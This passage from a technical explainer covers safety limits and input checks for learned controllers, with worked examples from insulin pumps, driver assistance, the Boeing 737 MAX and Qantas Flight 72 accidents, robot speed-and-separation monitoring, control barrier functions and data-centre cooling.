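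Neither set of limits protects an inattentive driver. In the 1.5 seconds that Section 2 allowed for a reaction, a car at the UN limits drifts about 2.2 metres, which on most roads puts it in the next lane. The worked example in Section 2 gave a limit of 0.4 metres per second squared, less than a seventh of the UN limit of 3. But a system held to 0.4 could not follow a bend with a radius of 300 metres at 30 metres a second, which requires the full 3. A fixed limit loose enough for bends is too loose to protect an inattentive driver on a straight road, and openpilot compensates by monitoring the driver's attention and letting the driver override the steering.

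According to the comma.ai post, doing nothing is always a safe option in a system of this kind, because the driver must never rely on the car to act. The panda can therefore block any message without working out what should replace it.

### Insulin delivery

An insulin pump cannot safely stop for long, because in type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or unconsciousness, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. An automated system typically reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and any of those adjustments could be wrong.

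OpenAPS, an open-source system that uses conventional rules rather than a learned model, caps an insulin pump's background rate at the lowest of three values: a maximum set by the user, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. The two multiples limit the rate even if the user sets the maximum far too high.

A permitted dose can still be dangerous if earlier doses have not finished working. Insulin on board is the amount already delivered that has yet to act:

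insulin on board = *d*₁*w*(*t* − *t*₁) + *d*₂*w*(*t* − *t*₂) + …

Here *d*₁ is the dose given at time *t*₁, and *w* is the fraction of that dose still to act, which falls from 1 to 0 over several hours. The checker allows a new dose only if this total would stay below a cap.

Suppose a faulty model outputs a dose of 0.2 units every five minutes, and each dose wears off evenly over four hours. Every dose is within the range limit of 0.5 units, but insulin on board climbs towards 4.8 units. A cap of 3 units on insulin on board takes effect after about an hour and a half. From then on, the pump can only replace insulin as it wears off. The cap is a cumulative limit whose allowance returns as the drug's effect fades.

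Power's *AIDANET for Type 1 Diabetes*, a page on a trial-listing site, summarises simulations in which Ellingsen, Dassau and colleagues ran a conventional controller with and without such a limit. The limit cut the risk of low-glucose events from 50% to 10% in the simulations, but real patients are less predictable. The total leaves out insulin that the user injects by hand without entering it in the system, and exercise can make the same amount of insulin act more strongly.

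*Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024) reports the first randomised trial of a neural network in this role. Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained the network to reproduce the doses of the university's existing controller, a conventional program that predicts glucose and solves an optimisation problem at each step. Fifteen adults used both in random order, in two consecutive 20-hour hotel sessions. The registry record, as reproduced in Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, lists 18 hours on each algorithm and shows that the participants knew which one they were using.

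Glucose stayed in the target range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre for 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and was below 70 for 2.0% and 1.8%, respectively. Given identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour. The network needed about a sixth as much computation as the original. Neither caused a serious adverse event.

The trial's safeguards included short sessions away from home and the exclusion of people with certain other illnesses. The model also copied a known controller, which was a safeguard because the researchers could compare every dose with the one the original would have given. The University of Virginia called the approach safe in its announcement, *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). A trial of fifteen people for less than a day each can't establish that, because the errors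 that matter most are rare.

Later work has moved to smaller networks and longer use at home. *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* is the October 2024 protocol for a trial of AIDANET, a Virginia system that can run without the user announcing meals. A 2026 systematic review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes a pilot of a smaller network by Pryor and colleagues. Six adults spent one week on their usual commercial systems and one week on AIDANET. The network took up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version.

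Mean glucose was 161 milligrams per decilitre on AIDANET and 168 in the usual-care week, and participants spent 1.6% of the time below 70. Without meal announcements, glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and the doses were identical whenever glucose was below 70.

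The 0.0317-unit figure covers 99% of doses and doesn't limit the difference in the rest, which is about three doses a day at one decision every five minutes. Even differences within 0.0317 units could add up. Over four hours, 48 differences of that size in the same direction would total 1.5 units. An extra 1.5 units would lower a glucose reading from 130 to 54 in a person whose glucose falls by 50 for each unit. Such a run of errors is unlikely, and the sensor would show the fall, but a limit on insulin on board restricts the total even if the errors don't cancel out.

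Newer trials test versions that differ more from the original controller. TrialX, a trial-listing service, describes a test of one called AIDANET+BPS_RL, in which "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Participants spend three days at a hotel before they use it at home for seven. Another TrialX listing describes a study that compares AIDANET with and without a feature that anticipates the user's needs. Both studies require each participant to have a companion who knows the emergency procedures for severe low glucose. If a network learns its own dosing, there is no original controller whose doses it should match, so the limits on dose and insulin on board matter more.

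### How a limit that resets can fail

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of limiting each action but not their total. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used fixed logic rather than a learned model, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On each flight, MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors.

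Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018. According to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation lasted just over nine seconds. Boeing had raised the maximum movement from 0.6 degrees during development.

MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, had a slew-rate limit on its movement of the stabiliser and a limit on the size of each movement. But it reset whenever a pilot used the electric trim switch to move the stabiliser back and then released the switch. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS could move the stabiliser by another 2.5 degrees, so the pilots' corrections allowed it to act again. On Lion Air Flight 610, a faulty sensor reading led to more than 20 activations before the aircraft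 hit the sea.

The same thing began on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. A month later, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published the stabiliser positions in its preliminary report, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The pilots brought it back only slightly, and a second activation, about 20 seconds after the start of the first, moved it from 2.3 to 0.4. The pilots then switched off the electric trim. They later used it again, which allowed one last activation, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards. The two accidents killed 346 people.

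Boeing's safety assessment treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one because it assumed pilots would fully undo each before the next. The Ethiopian figures show how much depended on pilots undoing each one fully. The assessment also assumed that pilots would react quickly. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser moves 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reaches the full 2.5 within ten.

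The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event. The new software also limits the total distance MCAS can move the stabiliser to what the pilots can counteract with the control column alone.

### The cost of slowness

A slew-rate limit delays every large change, including correct ones. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from the start stops in 56 metres. If a comfort rule lets the braking increase by only 4 metres per second squared each second, the brakes take two seconds to reach that strength and the car needs 85 metres to stop. Section 6 describes a real case in which a safeguard delayed braking.

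The delay caused by a rate limit can also make a control loop unstable. For example, a controller might request a command that swings smoothly between −10 and 10 and back every 4 seconds, with a limit of 5 units a second. The command can travel only 10 units in each two-second half-cycle, so it moves between −5 and 5. It keeps moving in the old direction until the request crosses it, so it turns about two-thirds of a second late. If the total delay around the loop reaches half a cycle, each correction arrives when the error has already reversed and makes the next error larger.

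A Saab Gripen fighter with a conventional flight-control system crashed during a display over Stockholm in August 1993. The pilot moved the stick so rapidly that the control surfaces could not keep up, even at their maximum rate. His corrections took effect late, and the aircraft's oscillations grew until he ejected. A rate limit in software has the same effect as this limit in the machinery.

A lower-level controller that adds up past errors can worsen the delay a limit causes. While the limit holds the actuator back, the error persists and the sum keeps growing, so the controller keeps driving the actuator even after the target is reached. Engineers prevent this by pausing the sum whenever the limit is active, which requires the guardrail to signal the controller when that happens.

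Safety calculations also have to include the time a machine takes to change from one command to the next. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) describes a safety filter for a four-legged robot that treats the current command as part of the robot's state, because the robot cannot drop it instantly. If the filter assumed an instant stop, it would treat some unsafe states as safe. At every step, it predicts whether the robot could still come to rest without hitting anything, testing 120 laser readings at 20 future moments. The paper's proof covers an idealised model that updates continuously. On two real-world courses, the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of its attempts.

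Where one direction is clearly safer, engineers can let commands move faster that way, as openpilot does when it releases the steering. A heater can have a limit on how fast its power rises and none on how fast it falls. That doesn't work for chlorine dosing, where neither raising nor lowering the dose is always safe.

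## How are inputs checked before the model uses them?

Input checks look for false readings, such as that of the faulty chlorine sensor in Section 2, before the learned model acts on them. Limits on commands reduce the damage from such readings but don't detect them. Simple input checks examine one sensor at a time. More demanding ones compare a sensor's reading with those from other sensors, with the laws of physics or with the model's training data.

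### Checks on a single sensor

A type check confirms that an input is a number, and a unit check confirms that the number is in the expected unit. Together they catch empty fields, error messages and "not a number" (NaN), a value that computers store after an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. Comparing NaN with a limit always gives "false", so a rule that rejects readings below 0 or above 1,000 lets NaN through, but a rule that accepts only readings from 0 to 1,000 stops it.

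Both rules can miss a unit error if the sensor doesn't send its unit. A flow of 300 cubic metres an hour is about 83 litres a second. If the sensor sends 83 and the model treats it as cubic metres an hour, the model will add less than a third of the chlorine needed. A language-model agent takes text as input, and a type check cannot distinguish an ordinary document from one with hidden instructions (Section 8).

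A range check rejects values that the sensor or the plant could not produce. Many industrial sensors send their readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A broken wire carries no current, so the check can distinguish a break from a reading of zero. But it does not catch a meter that shows 200 when the true flow is 300, because 200 is an ordinary flow.

A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the last one it accepted:

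|*x* − *x*₀| ≤ *r*(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *x* is the new reading at time *t*, *x*₀ is the last accepted reading at time *t*₀, and *r* is the fastest change that engineers expect. The check catches sudden jumps, such as those from a loose connector, but misses slow drift. It can also reject a real change. Suppose *r* is 10 cubic metres an hour per second, and a pump failure suddenly cuts the flow from 500 to 200 cubic metres an hour. The check rejects the new readings for 30 seconds, until the allowed change reaches 300. If the allowed change didn't grow with time, the check would never accept the new flow.

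A reading can also be correct but too old. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers robots that use learned models, notes that cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors work at different rates and with different delays, so a robot's target can be out of date before the robot moves. If an object moves at 1 metre a second and the camera image is 0.2 seconds old, the object may be 20 centimetres from where the image shows it. An age check compares the reading's timestamp with the current time, but it misses old readings that an intermediate program has given a new timestamp.

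A frozen sensor sends the same number repeatedly, with a fresh timestamp each time. Real measurements usually vary slightly, so a long run of identical values suggests a fault. The run length that should trigger an alarm depends on how often a healthy sensor repeats itself. Suppose a healthy sensor sends one reading a second, and each has a 30% chance of equalling the one before, independently of the rest. An alarm after 10 repeats would then go off falsely about every three days, and an alarm after 15 about every three years. The check misses a stuck sensor if electrical noise makes its output vary. It also raises false alarms when the quantity being measured is constant, such as the flow through a closed valve.

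### Comparing several sensors

If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Adding a third sensor makes it possible to identify the odd one. If three chlorine sensors read 0.48, 0.52 and 5.0 milligrams per litre, their average is 2.0, but their median, the middle value, is 0.52. The median stays between the two good readings however large the third sensor's error becomes. The original version of MCAS (Section 3) used only one sensor on each flight, so it had no other reading to compare it with.

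The median works only while most of the sensors are right. An error that all of them share is invisible to any comparison between them. Each reading is the sum of the true value, the shared error and the sensor's own error:

reading 1 = truth + shared error + own error 1

reading 2 = truth + shared error + own error 2

Subtracting one sensor's reading from another's removes both the true value and any error they share, so the difference is the same however large that error is. Three chlorine sensors that a technician calibrated with the same faulty solution can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

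Even a rare shared cause can be a greater risk than independent failures. If each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same day is about 3 in a million. If a shared cause, such as a blocked sampling pipe, also affects all three on 20 days in a million, it is nearly seven times as likely as independent failures to make the median wrong. Adding a fourth sensor on the same pipe would not help.

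Airbus encountered a shared error in December 1991, during a test flight of its A340. The computers compared three sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the later Qantas accident described below, two sensors on one side were temporarily wrong together, so the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus redesigned the software, and the new version contained the flaw behind that accident.

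Engineers can reduce shared errors by using sensors that work on different principles, sit in different places and have separate power supplies. They can also check a reading against a measurement of a different physical quantity.

### Checking against physics

Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. For a tank with a surface area of 500 square metres, engineers can write this mass balance as

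inflow − outflow = 500 × rate at which the level rises

If 300 cubic metres an hour enter and 250 leave, the level should rise by 0.1 metres an hour. If the inflow meters wrongly read 200, the formula predicts that the level will fall by 0.1 metres an hour, but the level sensor shows it rising. This mismatch reveals the error even if three inflow meters all read 200, because the level sensor does not have the same fault.

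A mass balance can fail because the inflow meter, the outflow meter or the level sensor is wrong, or because the tank is leaking, and the check doesn't show which. It can also miss errors that nearly cancel. If both flow meters read 10% low, they show 270 and 225 cubic metres an hour, and the predicted rise is 0.09 metres an hour instead of 0.1. Small errors also take time to detect. One centimetre of level is 5 cubic metres of water, so if the level sensor is accurate only to a centimetre, a mismatch of 5 cubic metres an hour takes at least an hour to show.

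Chlorine is harder to check in this way because it is used up as it reacts with dirt in the water. The pump in Section 2 added 4 milligrams per litre at its maximum rate. If the untreated water contains no chlorine, a reading of 5 must be wrong. A reading of 2 could mean that the sensor shows half the true value, or that dirt has used up half the chlorine. The water needs no extra chlorine in the first case and may need more in the second, but the balance cannot be used to tell which case applies.

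### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can respond badly even when every reading is correct, if its training data contained nothing similar. A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far each new input is from that data.

A common measure accounts for the way quantities normally move together. At a waterworks, the flow and the pumps' use of electricity usually rise and fall together. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two readings, each expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, and let *ρ* be their correlation. The squared distance from the training data is

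*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

If *ρ* is 0.9 and both readings are two standard deviations above average, *d*² is about 4. If the flow is two standard deviations above average and the electricity use is two below, *d*² is 80. A range check would pass both readings in the second case because neither is unusual by itself, but high flow with little electricity use is very rare in the model's training data.

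The designer then has to choose a threshold for *d*². If the training data follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs has a *d*² above 13.8. At one reading a second, a threshold of 13.8 therefore produces about 86 false alarms a day. If 10 readings that day are unfamiliar and the detector misses 1 of them, it raises about 95 alarms, of which 9 are real, so an operator who investigates them all finds a problem about one time in eleven. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the agencies behind the guidance on industrial AI in Section 1, tell operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real events. They also warn that alarm errors can distract staff and cause unnecessary shutdowns.

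Raising the threshold to 27.6 cuts false alarms to about one every twelve days, but the detector then misses milder departures from the training data. Waiting for three alarms in a row helps less than it might seem to, because successive readings are similar and false alarms therefore tend to come in runs.

These detectors also miss faults that produce normal-looking readings, such as a flow meter stuck at the average flow. For camera images, developers often measure distance using the features that the neural network itself extracts, so if those features do not distinguish a new object from a familiar one, the detector will not either. Refitting the detector to recent data can make it miss more faults, because readings from a slowly failing sensor gradually become part of what it treats as normal.

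A model may handle an unfamiliar input well, and it may fail on an input that resembles thousands of others.

### What to do with a rejected reading

The software can flag the reading, hold the last good value, substitute an estimate or take the model out of control.

Flagging a reading passes it on with a warning attached. This preserves the original reading, but it protects the plant only if something responds to the warning. A model trained without such flags may not respond to them.

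Holding a sensor's last good value suits short gaps in its readings. The error is at most the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the length of the gap. If the flow can change by 10 cubic metres an hour each second and the dosing can tolerate an error of 50 cubic metres an hour, the hold can last 5 seconds. The designer also has to decide what happens if the sensor is still faulty after that.

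An estimate can stay in use longer. If the inflow meter fails, the mass balance gives the inflow as 250 + 500 × 0.1, or 300 cubic metres an hour. But the mass balance can no longer be used to check that number, because the two will always agree. Any error in the outflow meter carries into the estimate.

When no good substitute exists, the guardrail can hand control to a simpler system. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation. The backup controller must work without the failed sensor. For example, the backup in Section 1 injects a fixed amount of chlorine per cubic metre of water, so it cannot work when the flow meter has failed.

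Silently clipping a bad reading is worse than any of these options. Suppose a tank's temperature should lie between 0 and 120 degrees, the true value is 60, and a broken sensor reads 900. A range check would reject 900, but clipping turns it into 120, which is hot but believable. The model then turns the cooling up to full and overcools the tank. Later range checks accept the clipped value, and an engineer reading the log would see no sign of a broken sensor.

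Clipping makes more sense for outputs than for inputs, because every command inside the range is permitted. A reading of 900 from a broken sensor is no evidence that the tank is at the upper limit of 120 degrees. If the software replaces a reading, it should keep the original and mark the replacement.

### Qantas Flight 72

Qantas Flight 72 was an Airbus A330 with conventional flight-control software and no learned model. On 7 October 2008 it was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, among correct ones. Two minutes later the flight-control computers pushed the nose down.

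The aircraft descended only 690 feet, but the sudden movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit had probably put one quantity's label on another quantity's value. The first false angle of attack was 50.625 degrees. In the unit's binary format, the digits that represent 32,768 and 4,096 feet in an altitude represent 45 and 5.625 degrees in an angle of attack. An altitude of 37,000 feet contains both digits, which together make 50.625 degrees. The remaining 136 feet amount to about 0.2 degrees, too little for the flight recorder to register. The receiving computers could not detect from the label that the value was an altitude.

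The filter in those computers worked as follows:

1. It compared the three angles with their median 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, the computer rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal operation, the computer used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast this average could change. Airbus had avoided the median because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together and could be wrong together.
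3. If sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, the computer held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, without the median comparison that triggers a hold and without the rate limit. It then returned to normal operation.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could safely rely on an old angle reading while manoeuvring, so it required a fresh reading before another hold could begin. The filter handled single spikes, steady drift and sudden lasting errors. In September 2006 the same unit had produced spikes for half an hour with no reported effect on the aircraft's path.

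The filter failed when a second spike was present exactly as the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with these values:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| After the first spike, before the second | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
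| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computer did not reject the unit. An angle of 26 degrees indicated an approaching stall, in which the wings lose lift. In response, two protective functions together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to lower the nose. The rate limit had not applied to the jump up to 26 degrees, but it then slowed the return to the true angle. The pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

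Averaging hid the bad reading, much as clipping would have. The false reading was 50.6 degrees, but averaging it with a correct reading gave a combined angle of 26 degrees. If the combined angle had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a mode without one of the two protective functions.

The ATSB says that, in hindsight, a range check or rate limit on each sensor, or a comparison with the aircraft's pitch, could have prevented the dive or made it less severe. With the wings level, the angle of attack equals the pitch angle minus the angle of climb. If the nose is 2 degrees above the horizon and a sensor gives an angle of attack of 50 degrees, the aircraft would have to be descending at an angle of 48 degrees, which a steady altitude reading would contradict.

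The air data unit had its own range test, but the test ran before the step that mixed up the values. Most of the spikes, including the false angles of attack, would have passed it anyway. The ATSB recommends that such units check their results after each key stage of processing.

Airbus had considered spikes and believed that the filter could withstand any fault in a single unit. The ATSB judged that systematically examining every type of input, particularly during changes between modes, would probably have revealed the flaw. Such a search need not be large, since at 25 readings a second there are fewer than 20,000 ways to combine two spikes, each shorter than a second, with a gap of up to 1.2 seconds between them. But someone would have had to think to test two spikes, and neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen this kind of fault before. The A330 and A340 had only this one such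 accident in more than 28 million flight hours.

Airbus first told pilots to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. When the fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive.

The redesigned software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds. It also makes more comparisons among the three sensors and checks each one for oscillation. If it finds a problem, it rejects the faulty unit for the rest of the flight, so a unit that alternates between good and bad readings cannot keep coming back into use.

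The manufacturer of the air data unit also tried to catch the mix-up at its source by comparing the labels and values the unit sent with those it should have sent. In tests, this slowed the unit's most frequent tasks, so the manufacturer instead made an existing transmission test stricter. That test now responds after two consecutive failures rather than three.

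## Which limits can be fixed in advance, and which must follow the situation?

Engineers can fix a limit in advance when the harm a command does is the same in every state of the system. Running a dosing pump above its rated speed wears out the gears whatever is happening in the pipe, so one maximum speed is enough. The harm from 10 litres of chlorine solution an hour depends on how much water is flowing, so a limit that protects the people drinking the water has to change with the flow.

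### Why one number may not suit every state

In the notation that Lin and Xu use for their safety filter, *x* is the state of the system, *u* is a command and *f*(*x*, *u*) is the state that follows. A function *h* gives each state a number, which is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or more otherwise. The allowed set contains every command that leads to a safe state:

*U*(*x*) = all commands *u* for which *h*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) ≥ 0

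If the system starts in a safe state and the guardrail sends only commands from *U*(*x*), every later state is also safe. This works only if every safe state has at least one allowed command. For the car approaching a wall in Section 1, *h* must therefore depend on the braking distance as well as the distance to the wall.

A fixed limit takes no account of *x*, so every command it permits must belong to *U*(*x*) in all the states the system might reach. In mathematical terms, those commands must lie in the intersection of all the allowed sets, which can be too small to be useful. Suppose a waterworks has to add between 1 and 4 milligrams of chlorine to each litre of water, using the same solution as in Section 2 but a larger pump:

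| Flow of water (cubic metres an hour) | Lowest safe pump rate (litres an hour) | Highest safe pump rate (litres an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 500 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 |

The only pump rate that is safe at all three flows is 10 litres an hour, so a fixed limit would leave the learned model no range to adjust within. If the flow can also reach 1,200 cubic metres an hour, where the lowest safe rate is 12 litres an hour, no single rate is safe at every flow and no fixed limit works. A checker that reads the flow meter can instead recompute the lowest and highest safe rates whenever the flow changes.

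The permitted concentration, a limit on a result, is the same in every row of the table. The limit changes with the situation only when engineers convert it into a pump rate. Many context-dependent limits arise this way.

Engineers can sometimes make a fixed limit useful by restricting the states the system can enter. If a storage tank keeps the flow between 400 and 800 cubic metres an hour, any pump rate from 8 to 16 litres an hour is always safe.

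### A robot near a person

Suppose a robot is moving towards a person at speed *v*. It continues at that speed for a reaction time *t*, while its sensors and software register the person, and then brakes at a rate *a*. It travels *vt* before braking and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. To stop before it reaches a person at distance *d*, it needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

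The table shows the limit for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared. In the last column, the person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second until the robot has stopped.

| Distance | Speed limit, person standing still | Speed limit, person approaching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.46 m/s | 1.27 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.64 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.07 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
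| Contact | 0 | 0 |

A fixed speed limit that prevented collisions at every distance would have to be zero, because no other speed is allowed at contact, so the robot could never move. Factories traditionally solved this with a fence. If nobody can come within 2 metres of a robot, and the robot can stop within that distance, a fixed limit of 2.46 metres a second is safe.

The robot safety standard ISO 10218-2, revised in 2025, offers speed-and-separation monitoring as an alternative to a fence. The method comes from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), and applies to both conventional and learned controllers. The required distance between the person and the robot includes how far the robot moves while it reacts and brakes, as in the formula above, and how far the person moves in the same time. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6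 metres a second. The distance also includes allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

Those allowances matter most at close range. If they add up to 0.3 metres, the speed limit at 2 metres falls from 1.27 to 1.09 metres a second, and at half a metre the robot must already have stopped.

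The standards also allow some robots to touch people if the force and pressure stay below set thresholds. A low fixed speed can then be useful even at contact, because a gentle touch no longer counts as harm.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function extends this calculation to other systems. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The guardrail then permits a command only if

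d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The left side is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and *α* is a positive constant chosen by the designer. Far from the edge of the safe set, *h* is large and can fall quickly. The limit on how fast *h* can fall tightens as the system approaches the edge, where *h* must not fall at all. A system that starts inside the safe set and always satisfies the inequality therefore never leaves the set.

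For a computer that sends commands in steps, the equivalent rule lets *h* lose at most a fixed fraction of its value at each step. If that fraction is 100%, the next state only has to be safe, which is the condition Lin and Xu use.

For the robot, a suitable *h* is the distance left over after stopping:

*h* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*)

If the person stands still, the distance *d* shrinks at the rate *v*. The command *u* is the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The inequality then becomes

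*u* ≤ (*αh* − *v*) / (*t* + *v*/*a*)

For a robot moving at 1 metre a second, with *α* set to 1 per second, the limit changes with distance as follows:

| Distance | Distance left over after stopping | Limit on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.55 m | May speed up at 0.79 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.55 m | Must brake at 0.64 m/s² or more |
| 0.45 m | 0 | Must brake at 1.43 m/s² or more |

At the edge, the required braking is *v*/(*t* + *v*/*a*), which is always less than *a*, so the robot can always do what the rule requires.

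The value of *α* determines how early the robot starts to brake. With *α* set to 3, the robot in the middle row could still speed up at 0.93 metres per second squared, but would have to brake harder later. Both settings are safe in theory, but the lower one leaves more room for errors in the measured distance.

When a command has several numbers, the inequality is often a weighted limit like the one in Section 2, and projection finds the closest command that satisfies it. Here, though, the program has to recompute the weights and the cap at every step.

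Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, used a related inequality to filter the commands of a simulated robot arm. They trained a model to move across an empty table and later put obstacles in its way. Their program divides the table into a grid and calculates a quantity *V*, which is 0 at the goal, 1 at the obstacles and changes smoothly in between. It accepts the model's velocity *u* only if

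∇*V* · *u* ≤ −*kV*

Here ∇*V* gives the direction in which *V* rises fastest and how steep that rise is, and *k* is a positive constant. If the model's velocity breaks the inequality, the program replaces it with the closest velocity that satisfies the inequality. The arm avoids the new obstacles without the model being retrained.

This inequality is stricter than a control barrier function because it requires progress towards the goal as well as safety. The left side is zero when the velocity is zero, so a stationary arm violates the inequality everywhere except at the goal. A designer who wanted an arm that could wait for a person to pass would need a different rule.

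The program also has to recalculate *V* when an obstacle moves. Fawn and Scheutz acknowledge that a short-lived restriction could end before the calculation finishes. They describe their system as a proof of concept.

All of these methods depend on knowing how the system will respond to a command. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that keeping a generator's output within its range is easy, but keeping the resulting voltages and power flows safe is hard because the grid responds in complicated ways. It also warns that uncertain demand, like the mismatch between model and reality described in Section 1, can break a constraint that holds in theory. The review found few trials on real equipment, mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy systems.

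### Cooling data centres and other large buildings

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. Chillers cool the water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A rule-based program normally decides which machines to run and sends them setpoints.

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a learned system that recommended settings to the operators of Google's data centres, who applied them by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the best ones against limits the operators had set.

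The software ran in the cloud, so a local control system at each data centre checked the actions again against its own limits before carrying them out. A local check can stop a bad command even if the fault is in the cloud software or the connection. Google gave the system a narrow operating range at first, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

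DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building controls, to adapt the method to commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits much more fully. The system chose 12 settings at a time, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations.

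An action constraint applies to the command itself. For example, a chiller's water setpoint had to be between 40 and 52 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 to 11 degrees Celsius). Software can guarantee such a limit by never sending a value outside the range.

An observation constraint limits what the sensors will measure later. An example is a rule that the water supplied to the building must not exceed 45 degrees Fahrenheit. Whether a command will break that rule depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the condition of the machines. The software has to predict the result, so it can reliably stay within the limit only if its predictions are right.

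At each five-minute step, the system worked as follows:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied the action constraints. Most were close to the previous action, and some were further away.
2. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained measurements would reach.
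3. The system rejected a candidate if any of those predictions came too close to its limit. For an upper limit, a candidate passed only if

   average prediction + *m* × spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

4. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it tried a promising but less certain candidate, to collect new data.

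The researchers set *m* to 1. Suppose the limit is 45 degrees and the average prediction for each of two candidates is 44.2. The networks' predictions for the first candidate have a spread of 0.5 degrees, so the sum is 44.7 and the candidate passes. The spread for the second is 1.1 degrees, which brings the sum to 45.3, and the system rejects that candidate. The allowed set therefore shrinks when the networks disagree. The experiments in step 4 also stay inside the limits, because the system draws them from the candidates that passed.

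The spread is an imperfect measure of risk. Even if the prediction errors followed a bell-shaped distribution with that spread, a candidate that barely passed would break the limit about one time in six. The ten networks also learned from the same data, so they can all be wrong in the same way, like the three sensors in Section 4 that shared a calibration error.

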